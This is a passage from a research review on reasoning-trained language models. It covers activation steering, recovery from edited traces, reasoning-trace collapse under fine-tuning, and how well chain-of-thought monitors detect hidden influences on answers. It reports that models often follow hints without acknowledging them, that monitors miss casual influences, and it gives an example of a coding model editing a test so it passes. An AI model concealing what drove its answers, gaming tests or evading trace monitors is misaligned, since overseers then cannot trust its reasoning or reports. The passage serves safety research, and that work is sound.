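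These savings are possible because many checks achieve nothing. In 1,000 traces from the small model, 42.6% of the paragraphs expressing doubt came after it had already reached the right answer, and in 97% of those cases the check left the answer unchanged. But some checks correct mistakes, and a fixed direction suppresses those too. Accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 7 points in models of every size. When the direction was applied at full strength, the small model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at hard problems.

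Vitenko then tried to make the steering selective. A probe could predict fairly well when a useful check was about to begin, ranking a randomly chosen useful case above a randomly chosen other case 84% of the time. Yet neither of the two selective versions he tested improved the balance between length and accuracy. As with the biases that Liu and Sreedhar studied, the activations contained the relevant information, but he could not use it to steer the model more precisely.

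### Recovery from edits to the trace

A developer can also intervene by changing the words of the trace. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine reasoning-trained models at five points in their own traces, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They made one of seven changes:

- a correct next step written by another model
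- a paraphrase of the whole trace so far
- random characters
- an unrelated passage from Wikipedia
- a wrong next step
- a false mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about another topic

Each model then continued from the altered trace eight times and passed if at least five answers were correct. The models recovered almost every time in most conditions, though the smallest did worst and early edits did more damage than late ones. Even after five successive wrong steps, with some reasoning between them, the two strongest models kept more than 99% of their accuracy.

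All nine models had solved every problem beforehand, so the recovery rates apply to problems well within their ability. Mathematics, science and logic problems also make recovery easier because the original question stays in the prompt and the model can check a wrong step against it. The model has no such check when it decides whether to refuse a borderline request or which style to reason in. This may be why changing the first sentence or even the first word of a trace had such large effects in the studies by Yamaguchi and colleagues and Van Deventer and colleagues.

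Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose right after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing instead lowered it to under 8%. It removed many of the doubtful phrases, and the models continued in the same confident style. Although the paraphrases preserved the meaning, they caused the most consistent drop in correct answers. They also shortened the reasoning by 22% to 62% in seven of the nine models. Tidying a trace without changing its content can therefore make a model less careful.

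Adding "Wait" after an edit helped most when the edit introduced another topic. On logic problems, it raised the pass rate by 20.5 points for such edits made early in the trace, and by about 3 points or less for the other six kinds of edit.

Recovery seems to depend more on the model than on the trace. When von Recum and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue altered traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it passed on 97.1% of problems. The small model passed on 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's traces, hardly more than the 65.3% it passed with its own. However, recovery can require much more reasoning. The Wikipedia passage made the reasoning at least 53% longer in every model, and more than seven times as long in the smallest.

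The recovery test covered only reasoning-trained models, so it doesn't show how they compare with chat-tuned ones. A separate test, in which models look for the first mistake in a written solution, included two closely related models, the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The Thinking version did much better on three tasks, including word sorting (50.8% against 2.8%) and logical deduction (76.8% against 57.2%). The two were within a percentage point of each other on multi-step arithmetic and tracking shuffled objects. Reasoning training may therefore help a model notice some kinds of error in a given text, but this test doesn't measure whether it helps a model recover from errors in its own trace.

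### Recovery from steering itself

Steering keeps acting on every new token, whereas a model continues undisturbed after an edit to its trace. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recover while steering continues. They asked five chat-tuned models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was steered towards body positions while explaining how to calculate probability. It began with standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly relevant explanation.

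When steered, Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. The count excludes responses in which a model drifted back to the subject without saying so. The results do not establish whether the largest model did better because of its size, architecture or training.

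Reading its own off-topic text is enough to make the model restart, so it does not need to detect the steering. McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the beginnings of its own off-topic answers with steering switched off. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Leaving the steering on made restarts rarer, at 2% to 3% of cases, and less successful, with about half improving the answer.

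The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. In another test, a judge scored how relevant the rest of a steered answer was. The score was 8.7 when the model started the answer from scratch, 30.4 when it continued a relevant passage from an unsteered run, and 54.5 when it continued its own correction. Having relevant text to continue accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from something in the model's internal state.

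Instructions can strengthen this resistance. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. This resistance could protect a model against hostile steering, but it could also weaken steering that a developer uses for safety.

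Reasoning-trained models might recover from steering more often, since they have a long trace in which to detect a problem and they often write "Wait". McKenzie and colleagues did not test any reasoning-trained models. In the refusal experiment by Yang and colleagues, the trace that the distilled Llama wrote under steering made it more likely to comply, which is evidence against the idea for at least one model.

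## What does further fine-tuning do to a reasoning model?

Fine-tuning a reasoning model on ordinary questions and answers can make it stop reasoning, even as its accuracy on the new task rises. In one study, three of four models went from writing a complete reasoning trace for most chemistry questions to writing almost none, while their accuracy on those questions rose above 50%. Inexpensive changes to the training prevent much of this loss in most models. Nobody appears to have compared how much data reasoning-trained and chat-tuned models need to learn or unlearn the same behaviour.

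### Training on answers alone

Organisations often adapt a model to their field by fine-tuning it on questions paired with good answers. This data suits a chat-tuned model. But because it contains no reasoning traces, it can teach a reasoning-trained model to answer without one. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which models fine-tuned without chains of thought performed substantially worse or generalised poorly.

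Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, measured how far this can go. They call a trace valid if it is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the answer. An invalid trace is empty (a pair of thinking markers with nothing between them), missing or truncated (the model never closes it). They use two measures:

valid reasoning rate = responses with a valid trace / all responses

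conditional accuracy = correct responses with a valid trace / responses with a valid trace

Neither measure shows whether the reasoning is sound or affects the answer.

Take Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on chemistry and then tested on the GSM8K word problems. Its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 79.5%, as if it had become worse at mathematics. But its conditional accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.4%, while its valid reasoning rate fell from 98.4% to 60.2%. Out of every 1,000 responses:

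- About 602 had a valid trace, and 592 of those were correct.
- About 182 had a truncated trace and so gave no usable answer.
- About 217 had an empty trace. Since 795 responses were correct in total, some 203 of these must have been, or 94%.

Truncated traces therefore account for nearly all of the lost accuracy. Empty traces were more common but reduced accuracy very little, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not notice them.

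On the chemistry questions, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 54.1% after fine-tuning while the valid reasoning rate fell from 73.0% to zero, so the loss could not be seen from accuracy alone. Some of the accuracy gain came from finishing more often, because 27% of the original model's traces were truncated.

### Results by model and format

Twist and colleagues trained four models for three passes over 2,674 chemistry questions, each with a short explanation and an answer. They compared two formats for the missing trace, one without thinking markers and one with an empty pair. Qwen3's template includes the empty pair by default, while the other three models' templates leave the markers out. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the valid reasoning rate, in per cent. Each test had 256 questions, so most of the fine-tuned models' scores are uncertain by up to about 7 points.

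| Model and test | Before | No markers | Empty markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 28.9 / 73.0 | 52.3 / 0.0 | 54.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.3 / 98.4 | 96.3 / 96.3 | 79.5 / 60.2 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B, chemistry | 23.8 / 83.6 | 19.9 / 59.2 | 22.9 / 61.5 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B, GSM8K | 96.5 / 99.6 | 41.4 / 44.9 | 74.8 / 79.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chemistry | 32.4 / 57.4 | 54.5 / 0.2 | 43.2 / 70.9 |
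| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 85.9 / 93.8 | 69.9 / 58.6 | 70.1 / 100.0 |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 34.0 / 73.0 | 53.5 / 0.0 | 51.4 / 0.0 |
| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 94.5 / 100.0 | 92.4 / 99.4 | 93.0 / 99.8 |

Reasoning was worse with the default format in three of the models, while the format made little difference in Nemotron. On a third test, which covered programming, the valid reasoning rate stayed at 87% or higher except in the distilled Llama trained without markers, where it fell from 91.4% to 68.6%.

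OLMo failed differently from the others. Its traces were truncated, and on GSM8K nearly all of the truncated traces ended long before the length limit because the model stopped writing without closing them. A larger token allowance would not fix those traces. The distilled Llama shows that valid traces alone do not preserve accuracy. After training with empty markers, it wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K problem, but its accuracy dropped by almost 16 points.

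Reasoning can collapse quickly. In Qwen3-8B, the valid reasoning rate on chemistry fell to about 10% after about 1,600 examples, before training had completed one pass through the dataset. Lower learning rates generally preserved reasoning for longer, but the models also learned less chemistry. Reasoning collapsed in Qwen3-14B too. When Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on mathematics or code instead, the loss was often greatest in the subject the model was learning, where a developer would most want to inspect the reasoning.

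### Loss masking and teacher-written traces

Loss masking changes which tokens the model learns to produce. The training loss becomes

loss = −Σ mₜ × ln p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a masked one. It works as follows:

1. Software places an empty pair of thinking markers between the question and the answer.
2. It sets m to 0 for the empty trace and to 1 for every token of the answer.
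3. The model reads the markers as context, but training does not reward it for producing them.
4. When someone later uses the model, its habit of writing a trace should be largely intact, since no example has taught it to leave the trace empty.

Twist and colleagues tested this version and another that masks the question as well. They also tried distillation, in which GPT-5-mini saw each question with its answer and wrote a short summary of the reasoning that leads from one to the other. GPT-5-mini produced usable traces for 90% of the examples. The cells again give accuracy, then the valid reasoning rate.

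| Model and test | Trace masked | Trace and question masked | Teacher's traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 42.8 / 81.4 | 45.1 / 83.0 | 50.8 / 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 96.5 / 99.8 | 96.5 / 99.6 | 96.7 / 99.6 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B, chemistry | 20.7 / 61.9 | 31.8 / 71.3 | 10.9 / 23.6 |
| OLMo 3 Think 7B, GSM8K | 64.8 / 69.3 | 49.8 / 52.5 | 21.1 / 21.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, chemistry | 41.8 / 61.7 | 38.9 / 53.7 | 55.3 / 98.2 |
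| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 71.7 / 100.0 | 77.5 / 99.0 | 68.4 / 100.0 |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 44.3 / 75.4 | 50.0 / 82.0 | 44.7 / 97.9 |
| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 94.7 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 | 92.8 / 100.0 |

Masking preserved most of the reasoning in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron, but both scored lower on chemistry than after ordinary fine-tuning. Unfinished traces seem to explain the difference in Qwen3-8B. When the masked model finished its trace, it was right 52.5% or 54.1% of the time, depending on the mask, about as often as the version that had stopped reasoning. However, the questions on which a model finishes may be easier, which would bias this comparison in favor of the masked versions.

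The teacher's traces worked very well for Qwen3-8B and the distilled Llama, probably in part because they were short. For OLMo they were the worst option, even though they included the closing markers that the model then failed to write. Twist and colleagues suggest that OLMo's earlier reinforcement learning may be involved, but they did not test this. Masking takes less work because it needs no teacher, but neither method is safe to use on a new model without measuring the result.

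### Models with a thinking switch

In a hybrid model, training one mode can damage the other. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent at a given point in a group conversation. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases, averaged over the two decisions. Before training, the model scored 0.096 with thinking off and 0.536 with thinking on. Training on the decision alone raised the thinking-off score to 0.620 but lowered the thinking-on score to 0.367. After such training, the larger Qwen3-30B also scored lower with thinking on (0.562) than with it off (0.713), but its thinking-on score had risen from 0.494.

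Mendi and Bent then trained Qwen3-8B on its own traces, masking the traces so that only the decision counted toward the loss. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases but decided no better than before. They had kept only traces that led to the right decision, so the data covered cases the model could already handle. Reinforcement learning did not help either. When all the outputs for a prompt contain the same mistake, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

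*GRADE* (Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in Qwen3-14B after fine-tuning it to judge whether a tutor had recognised a student's mistake. The fine-tuned model had an F1 score of 0.72 with thinking off but only 0.22 with thinking on, compared with 0.52 with thinking on before fine-tuning. In thinking mode, the fine-tuned model's reasoning traces were empty, and it wrote out solutions to the mathematics problems instead of giving a verdict.

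Adding 1,000 synthetic examples of the two rarer verdicts brought the score with thinking on back to 0.72. The same examples did not improve the model with thinking off, so they probably fixed the form of the output more than the model's judgement. They also enlarged the training set by almost half, and Bhalerao and colleagues did not test whether adding 1,000 ordinary examples would have worked as well. The researchers report that every output was now readable, but not whether the model had started reasoning again.

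### Merging and self-distillation

Another remedy is to fine-tune in the ordinary way and then move the weights part of the way back. Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*, did this with four reasoning models trained on either Rust programming or text summarisation:

merged weights = original + α × (fine-tuned − original)

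Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The chosen α was the largest at which the model still began a reasoning trace for every prompt in a small calibration set.

Ordinary fine-tuning had cut the average share of responses with a trace to 49.2% for Rust and 34.0% for summaries. Merging restored it to 99.7% for both, and every merged model still did better on its new task than the original. Training on summaries had also lowered scores on three unrelated tests by an average of 12.7 points, and merging shrank that loss to 1.9 points. However, merging can reduce the gain on the new task. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen rose from 30.6% to 50.1% on Rust after fine-tuning, then fell to 41.6% after merging.

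Two simpler remedies did worse. Stopping training before the models lost their traces left them 7 to 11 points short of full fine-tuning on the new task. Forcing a fine-tuned model to write something in its trace did not fully restore its scores on the unrelated tests in any of six cases, so the missing trace was only part of the damage.

OLMo 3 kept writing traces throughout this study, which seems to conflict with its poor results in the chemistry experiment. Feng and colleagues counted any trace that contained text, even if it was truncated. But OLMo 3's scores on the unrelated tests fell by only 0.5 and 3.0 points, so truncation must have been much less common than it was on GSM8K after the chemistry training. The data and training settings must therefore matter as well as the model.

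In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found that fine-tuning OLMo 3 Think 7B on medical answers lowered its accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its outputs by 29%. They propose self-distillation, which uses the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy is given the example answer with each question, while the student copy, which writes the responses, is not. This method instead raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened outputs by only 9%, but it took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

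In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation with full mathematics solutions to five thinking models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families. All five became worse at competition mathematics, by 0.8 to 6.4 points, a decline that the medical test would have missed. In self-distillation, the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. Because the copy already has the solution, it gives low probability to words such as "wait", and the model learns to reconsider less often. When Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with thinking off and tested it with thinking on, its average hardly changed (59.1% to 59.0%).

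In another comparison, matched pairs of chat-tuned and thinking models were trained on a number puzzle called Countdown. The chat-tuned models gained slightly, from 55.3% to 55.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 48.8% to 49.4% for OLMo. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B fell from 77.6% to 76.5%, while that of OLMo rose from 67.9% to 69.5%. These changes are too small and mixed to show that thinking models are harder to adapt in general.

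Chat-tuned models also forget when developers fine-tune them, but a lower learning rate and smaller batches may be enough to prevent it. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), these settings lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a new tool-use task by about 1 point but kept its score on earlier abilities 9 points higher. Nobody has run the same search over training settings on a reasoning-trained model while tracking its reasoning traces.

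### What a developer has to check

A developer who adapts a chat-tuned model should test the new task, older abilities and refusals. For a reasoning-trained model, the developer should also measure the valid reasoning rate, both on the new task and on others. Empty, missing and truncated traces should be counted separately because they need different fixes. A hybrid model needs these tests in both modes. The output limit also affects the results. Kaur and colleagues' fine-tuned models matched or beat the originals when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but did worse at limits of 32,000 or more.

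Refusals need particular care if the model learned them by reasoning over a safety policy, because after further fine-tuning it may no longer write the trace in which it applied that policy. Twist and colleagues did not test refusals, so it is unknown whether trace collapse makes such a model less safe.

A developer who wants to remove knowledge from a reasoning model has to check its traces as well as its answers. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that a conventional method removed sensitive information from a model's answers but consistently left it in the traces. The paper's own method, R²MU, disrupts the activations behind the sensitive reasoning. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) tested R²MU on facts about fictional authors and found that reasoning broke down on at least 95% of questions about the authors the model was meant to forget. The trace typically fell into repetition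 and never closed.

Maccoby and Wang instead do not change the model's weights. A classifier finds the first sentence of the reasoning trace that reveals a fact the model is meant to forget. Software then cuts the trace there, inserts a trained vector and lets the model continue. This kept the facts out of every answer and nearly every trace, without any breakdowns. But the model still contains the information, so the method offers no protection against anyone who can run the weights without the filter.

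It is unclear whether these changes take more or less data in a reasoning-trained model than in a chat-tuned one, because the available figures come only from reasoning-trained models. Xie and colleagues made s1.1-7B refuse most harmful requests with ten examples, and about 1,600 examples were enough to remove most of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on chemistry questions. A proper comparison would train a matched pair of reasoning and chat-tuned models on increasing amounts of the same data and record when each one changes. The OLMo 3 models would suit this best because their earlier training data are public.

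## Are reasoning models easier or harder to monitor?

In direct comparisons, reasoning-trained models have been easier to monitor than chat-tuned ones, though their traces leave out a good deal. When a professor's opinion in the prompt changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged this 59% of the time and the chat-tuned DeepSeek-V3 only 7%. Monitors do much worse when the influence is a passing remark. The advantage may be shrinking, since OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its earlier models.

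### What a trace adds to an answer

A chat-tuned model's answer gives an observer a conclusion and any explanation the model offers. A reasoning trace may also contain the options the model rejected, its doubts and the parts of the prompt it considered. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared reasoning traces with final answers in 12 open reasoning-trained models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. The models chose the hinted wrong answer in 10,506 cases. For these cases, Young searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

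| | Hint appears in the answer (%) | Hint absent from the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hint appears in the trace | 32.4 | 55.4 |
| Hint absent from the trace | 0.5 | 11.8 |

Reading only the answers would reveal the hint in about 33% of cases, and reading the traces as well would reveal it in about 88%. The real gain is probably smaller, because some of the search words, such as "source" and "consistent", also appear in ordinary reasoning, and a long trace gives them more chances to appear. Leaving the hint out of the answer isn't necessarily concealment either, since the prompt asked for one option, which invites a short reply. GPT-OSS-120B used a search word in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers.

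Only people who can read the trace get this benefit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the traces, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning by default.

### Faithful traces and informative traces

A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. To be informative, it only has to help an observer predict or detect what the model does. If a coding model writes "I'll edit the test so that it passes" and then does so, that sentence is enough to catch the cheating, even if the rest of the trace is wrong about why the model abandoned the proper fix. Conversely, a trace in a private shorthand could reflect the computation exactly but be uninformative because observers can't read it.

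*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures how informative a reasoning trace is by its legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and its coverage, meaning whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A language model scores both. Several leading models did well on difficult benchmarks, but the method measures how models reason by default, not what they would write if they were trying to mislead.

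A trace can also shape an answer without revealing what lies behind it. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions on common sense, law-school admission problems and science. They recorded each model's answer before and after its reasoning, and its confidence in the final answer after every step:

cᵢ = p(final answer | prompt, steps 1 to i)

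Reasoning changed the answer in 65% of cases for DeepSeek's distilled models, but in only 25% for chat-tuned models and 24% for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. The distilled models were less certain at the start, so they may simply be worse at answering without a reasoning trace.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues then added a cue pointing to a particular option. In two of the distilled models, confidence in that option often rose during traces that never acknowledged the cue. QwQ-32B's confidence in the option started high and stayed high, even when the model said it was using the cue. QwQ-32B's trace is more useful to an observer than those of the distilled models, although it had less effect on the answer.

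### The case for reading traces

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that reasoning traces offer a new but fragile way to oversee AI systems. It gives two reasons why monitoring might work.

The first is necessity. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading models, information can only move up through the layers until the model writes a token. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so a calculation that needs more sequential work than 36 layers can do has to pass through the text. The trace therefore serves as working memory on hard tasks. People can usually read it because the model learned language from human writing.

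The second is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. This is less dependable, because the habit can change with training or circumstances.

Neither reason guarantees that the incriminating part of the reasoning will appear in the trace. Korbak and colleagues also note that monitoring depends on conditions that may not hold. Heavy reinforcement learning on final answers could make traces drift away from readable language, and new architectures could let models reason at length in their activations. Direct or indirect training pressure on traces can also make them less informative, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning.

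"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier checkpoint. The paper presents monitoring as an addition to other safety measures, not a replacement for them.

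### Does the model admit what changed its answer?

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested reasoning-trained and chat-tuned models in the same way:

1. The model reasons step by step and answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.
2. It answers again with a cue in the prompt that favours another option.
3. Chua and Evans keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued option.
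4. A judge model decides whether the reasoning says that the cue affected the choice. Merely repeating the cue does not count.

The chat-tuned models also reasoned before answering, but they did so in their visible reply. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model acknowledged the cue. The last column gives the highest rate among the seven chat-tuned models for each cue.

| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best chat-tuned model |
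|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside the correct option in the examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| An answer inserted as if the model had given it | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

No model did well on every cue. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost none of the models, reasoning-trained or not, produced output that gave the user's reply as the reason for the changed answer.

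Even a model that always disclosed the cue's influence might not score 100%, because models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Chua and Evans estimate that this happens on about 1% to 5% of questions. If a model switches to the cued option on 10% of questions and would have done so without the cue on 2%, the cue did not cause a fifth of its switches, so its highest possible score is 80%.

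Reasoning traces were often two to five times as long as the chat models' reasoning, so the reasoning models might have mentioned the cue only because they mention everything. To check this, Chua and Evans combined recall R (the share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledges the cue) with precision P (the share of acknowledgements that are true):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that always cited the cue as a reason for its answer, but followed it on only 20% of questions, would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. The reasoning models also had higher F1 scores than the chat-tuned models. Telling the chat-tuned models to include all relevant factors did not significantly help them.

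Some pairs are better matched than others. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but the Qwen comparison sets a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model against a 72-billion-parameter chat model, and Google has not said whether its two Gemini models share a base. DeepSeek's distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama allows a better comparison, because DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning a finished chat model on R1's output. The distilled model acknowledged the professor's opinion 48% of the time, and the original chat model almost never did. Fine-tuning was therefore enough to produce much of the effect, without reinforcement learning on the distilled model itself. Less of the effect carried over for the black square, which the distilled model acknowledged 9% of the time and R1 25%.

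Chua and Evans suspect that preference training makes chat models less candid, because a tidy justification looks better than an admission. They had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that reached the same answer, only one of which acknowledged the cue. Excluding ties, GPT-4o preferred the response without the acknowledgement in 63% to 71% of pairs, depending on the model. This evidence is indirect, since GPT-4o was standing in for the reward models that developers use.

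### Why the results sound so different

A rise from 7% to 59% is a large improvement, but in 41% of cases R1 still does not mention what influenced its answer. Comparisons of reasoning models with chat models therefore tend to reach hopeful conclusions, while research on whether an overseer could rely on the trace tends to raise concerns. Chua and Evans say that their results do not show high faithfulness in absolute terms.

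Tests on newer models also show how much the results depend on the method of measurement. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the 12 open models and six kinds of hint described above, and counted only cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method, which looked for set phrases and sent unclear cases to three other judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

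| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge (%) | Phrases, then three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor's opinion ranks second from the bottom when Sonnet judges whether the answer depended on the hint, but first when a phrase such as "the professor believes" is enough to count. Models evidently mention the professor nearly every time, but often don't say that the opinion determined their answer. A mention might be enough for an observer looking for possible influences, but not for one trying to explain the answer.

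Model size was a poor predictor of how often a model acknowledged hints. Of two 32-billion-parameter models, OLMo 3.1 Think acknowledged them in 81.0% of cases by Sonnet's count, but QwQ-32B did so in only 56.3%. Longer reasoning traces did not reliably raise the rate either. GPT-OSS-120B typically wrote 951 tokens of reasoning and acknowledged hints in 84.9% of cases, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think typically wrote 3,818 tokens and did so in 56.9%.

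### Influence from a passing remark

Hints that state the answer are easy to notice. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested subtler ones on seven reasoning-trained models. For example, a user booking a flight might mention that people have criticised one airline's labour practices, or a patient being assessed might mention that Mercury is in retrograde. Other tasks were hard science questions, with worked examples that always had the correct option in the same position, and programming tasks with a free choice of software library. A monitor built on GPT-5 read the reasoning trace and was told exactly which detail to look for.

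When the same influence came as an explicit instruction and changed the model's behaviour, the monitor detected it 60% to 94% of the time. With the casual version, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task and 11 points lower in a third. In the fourth, detection was close to the maximum with both versions. Adding instructions of the sort a developer might use to keep a model on topic reduced detection further. In everyday choices, such as booking a flight, it fell from 16% to 5%, although the remark still swayed the model.

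Detection improved when the model had to reason before a fact could influence its choice. Duzan and Cooper Stickland split the fact about the airline into a chain: a second company runs the airline, a third handles its baggage, and that third company was fined for withholding overtime pay. When the model had to find and connect these links, detection rose from 12% to 51%. This supports the necessity argument of Korbak and colleagues, but the monitor still missed about half of the cases.

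The study did not include chat-tuned models, so it does not show whether they would hide such influences more often. For the three Claude models, the monitor also received only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some acknowledgements. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model often reasons about being graded but does not always put this into words.

### Three kinds of monitorability test

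Several 2026 studies use public tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues. Van Deventer and colleagues ran six of the tests. In each one, a separate monitor model reads the trace without seeing the final answer.

- Intervention tests add something to the prompt that may influence the model, such as an answer hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it did.
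- Process tests ask whether the trace reveals the steps of a solution. The physics questions have known solutions that rely on particular theorems, and the score is the share of correct responses in which the monitor finds every theorem in at least one solution.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether the trace predicts something about the final response. In one, the model receives a question about a chart with the image missing, and the monitor predicts whether it will admit this or give a misleading answer.

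A monitor that flagged every trace would never miss a case, so the first and third kinds of test need a score that also penalises false alarms. For outcome-property tests it is the geometric mean:

g-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores √(1 × 0) = 0, while one with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.85.

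Intervention tests have a further difficulty, because a hint that changes nothing leaves nothing to detect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for this. If the model shows the target behaviour at rate p with the intervention and q without it, in n responses each, a question counts only when

p − q > 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

With 15 responses each, a rise from 20% to 60% passes the filter because 40 percentage points exceeds the threshold of about 32, but a rise from 20% to 40% does not. The score then comes from new responses, because the ones that passed the filter are likely to exaggerate the effect. On the process tests, the report's model, Beam, matched GLM-5.3-Flash.

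The same tests give some early evidence on new architectures. DiffusionGemma refines whole blocks of text instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as easy to monitor as the ordinary Gemma model. But DiffusionGemma still wrote its blocks in order, so reasoning that ran over many blocks remained largely sequential.

### How monitorability changes during training

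In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked the square of the g-mean while training Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Both models already wrote long traces, so the experiment shows the effect of more of this training rather than of turning a chat model into a reasoning model.

Most of the improvement in monitorability came in the first 300 training steps. The score rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following data, 0.11 with mathematics and 0.06 with science. Over the next 500 steps, it rose by another 0.03 with instruction-following data, did not rise with science and fell by 0.04 with mathematics. These figures use the best checkpoint in each period, so they overstate the gains if the scores are noisy. Monitorability did not reliably improve with problem solving, and in some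 subjects the two moved in opposite directions.

Monitorability was also lower on harder test questions. This can still fit the necessity argument, because a model given a hint doesn't have to solve the question, and following the hint takes little reasoning. When the airline experiment made the influence itself hard to process, detection rose. Monitorability seems to depend on whether the behaviour the monitor is looking for requires reasoning, rather than on whether the question does.

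Developers can also train directly for monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that this training substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, and improved prediction of safety-related behaviour in models that still had it.

### Does trace compliance predict monitorability?

If a model can write its trace to order, it might also be able to keep telling details out of it. Van Deventer and colleagues looked for a link by comparing trace compliance with monitorability in 12 reasoning-trained models. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, then for n models

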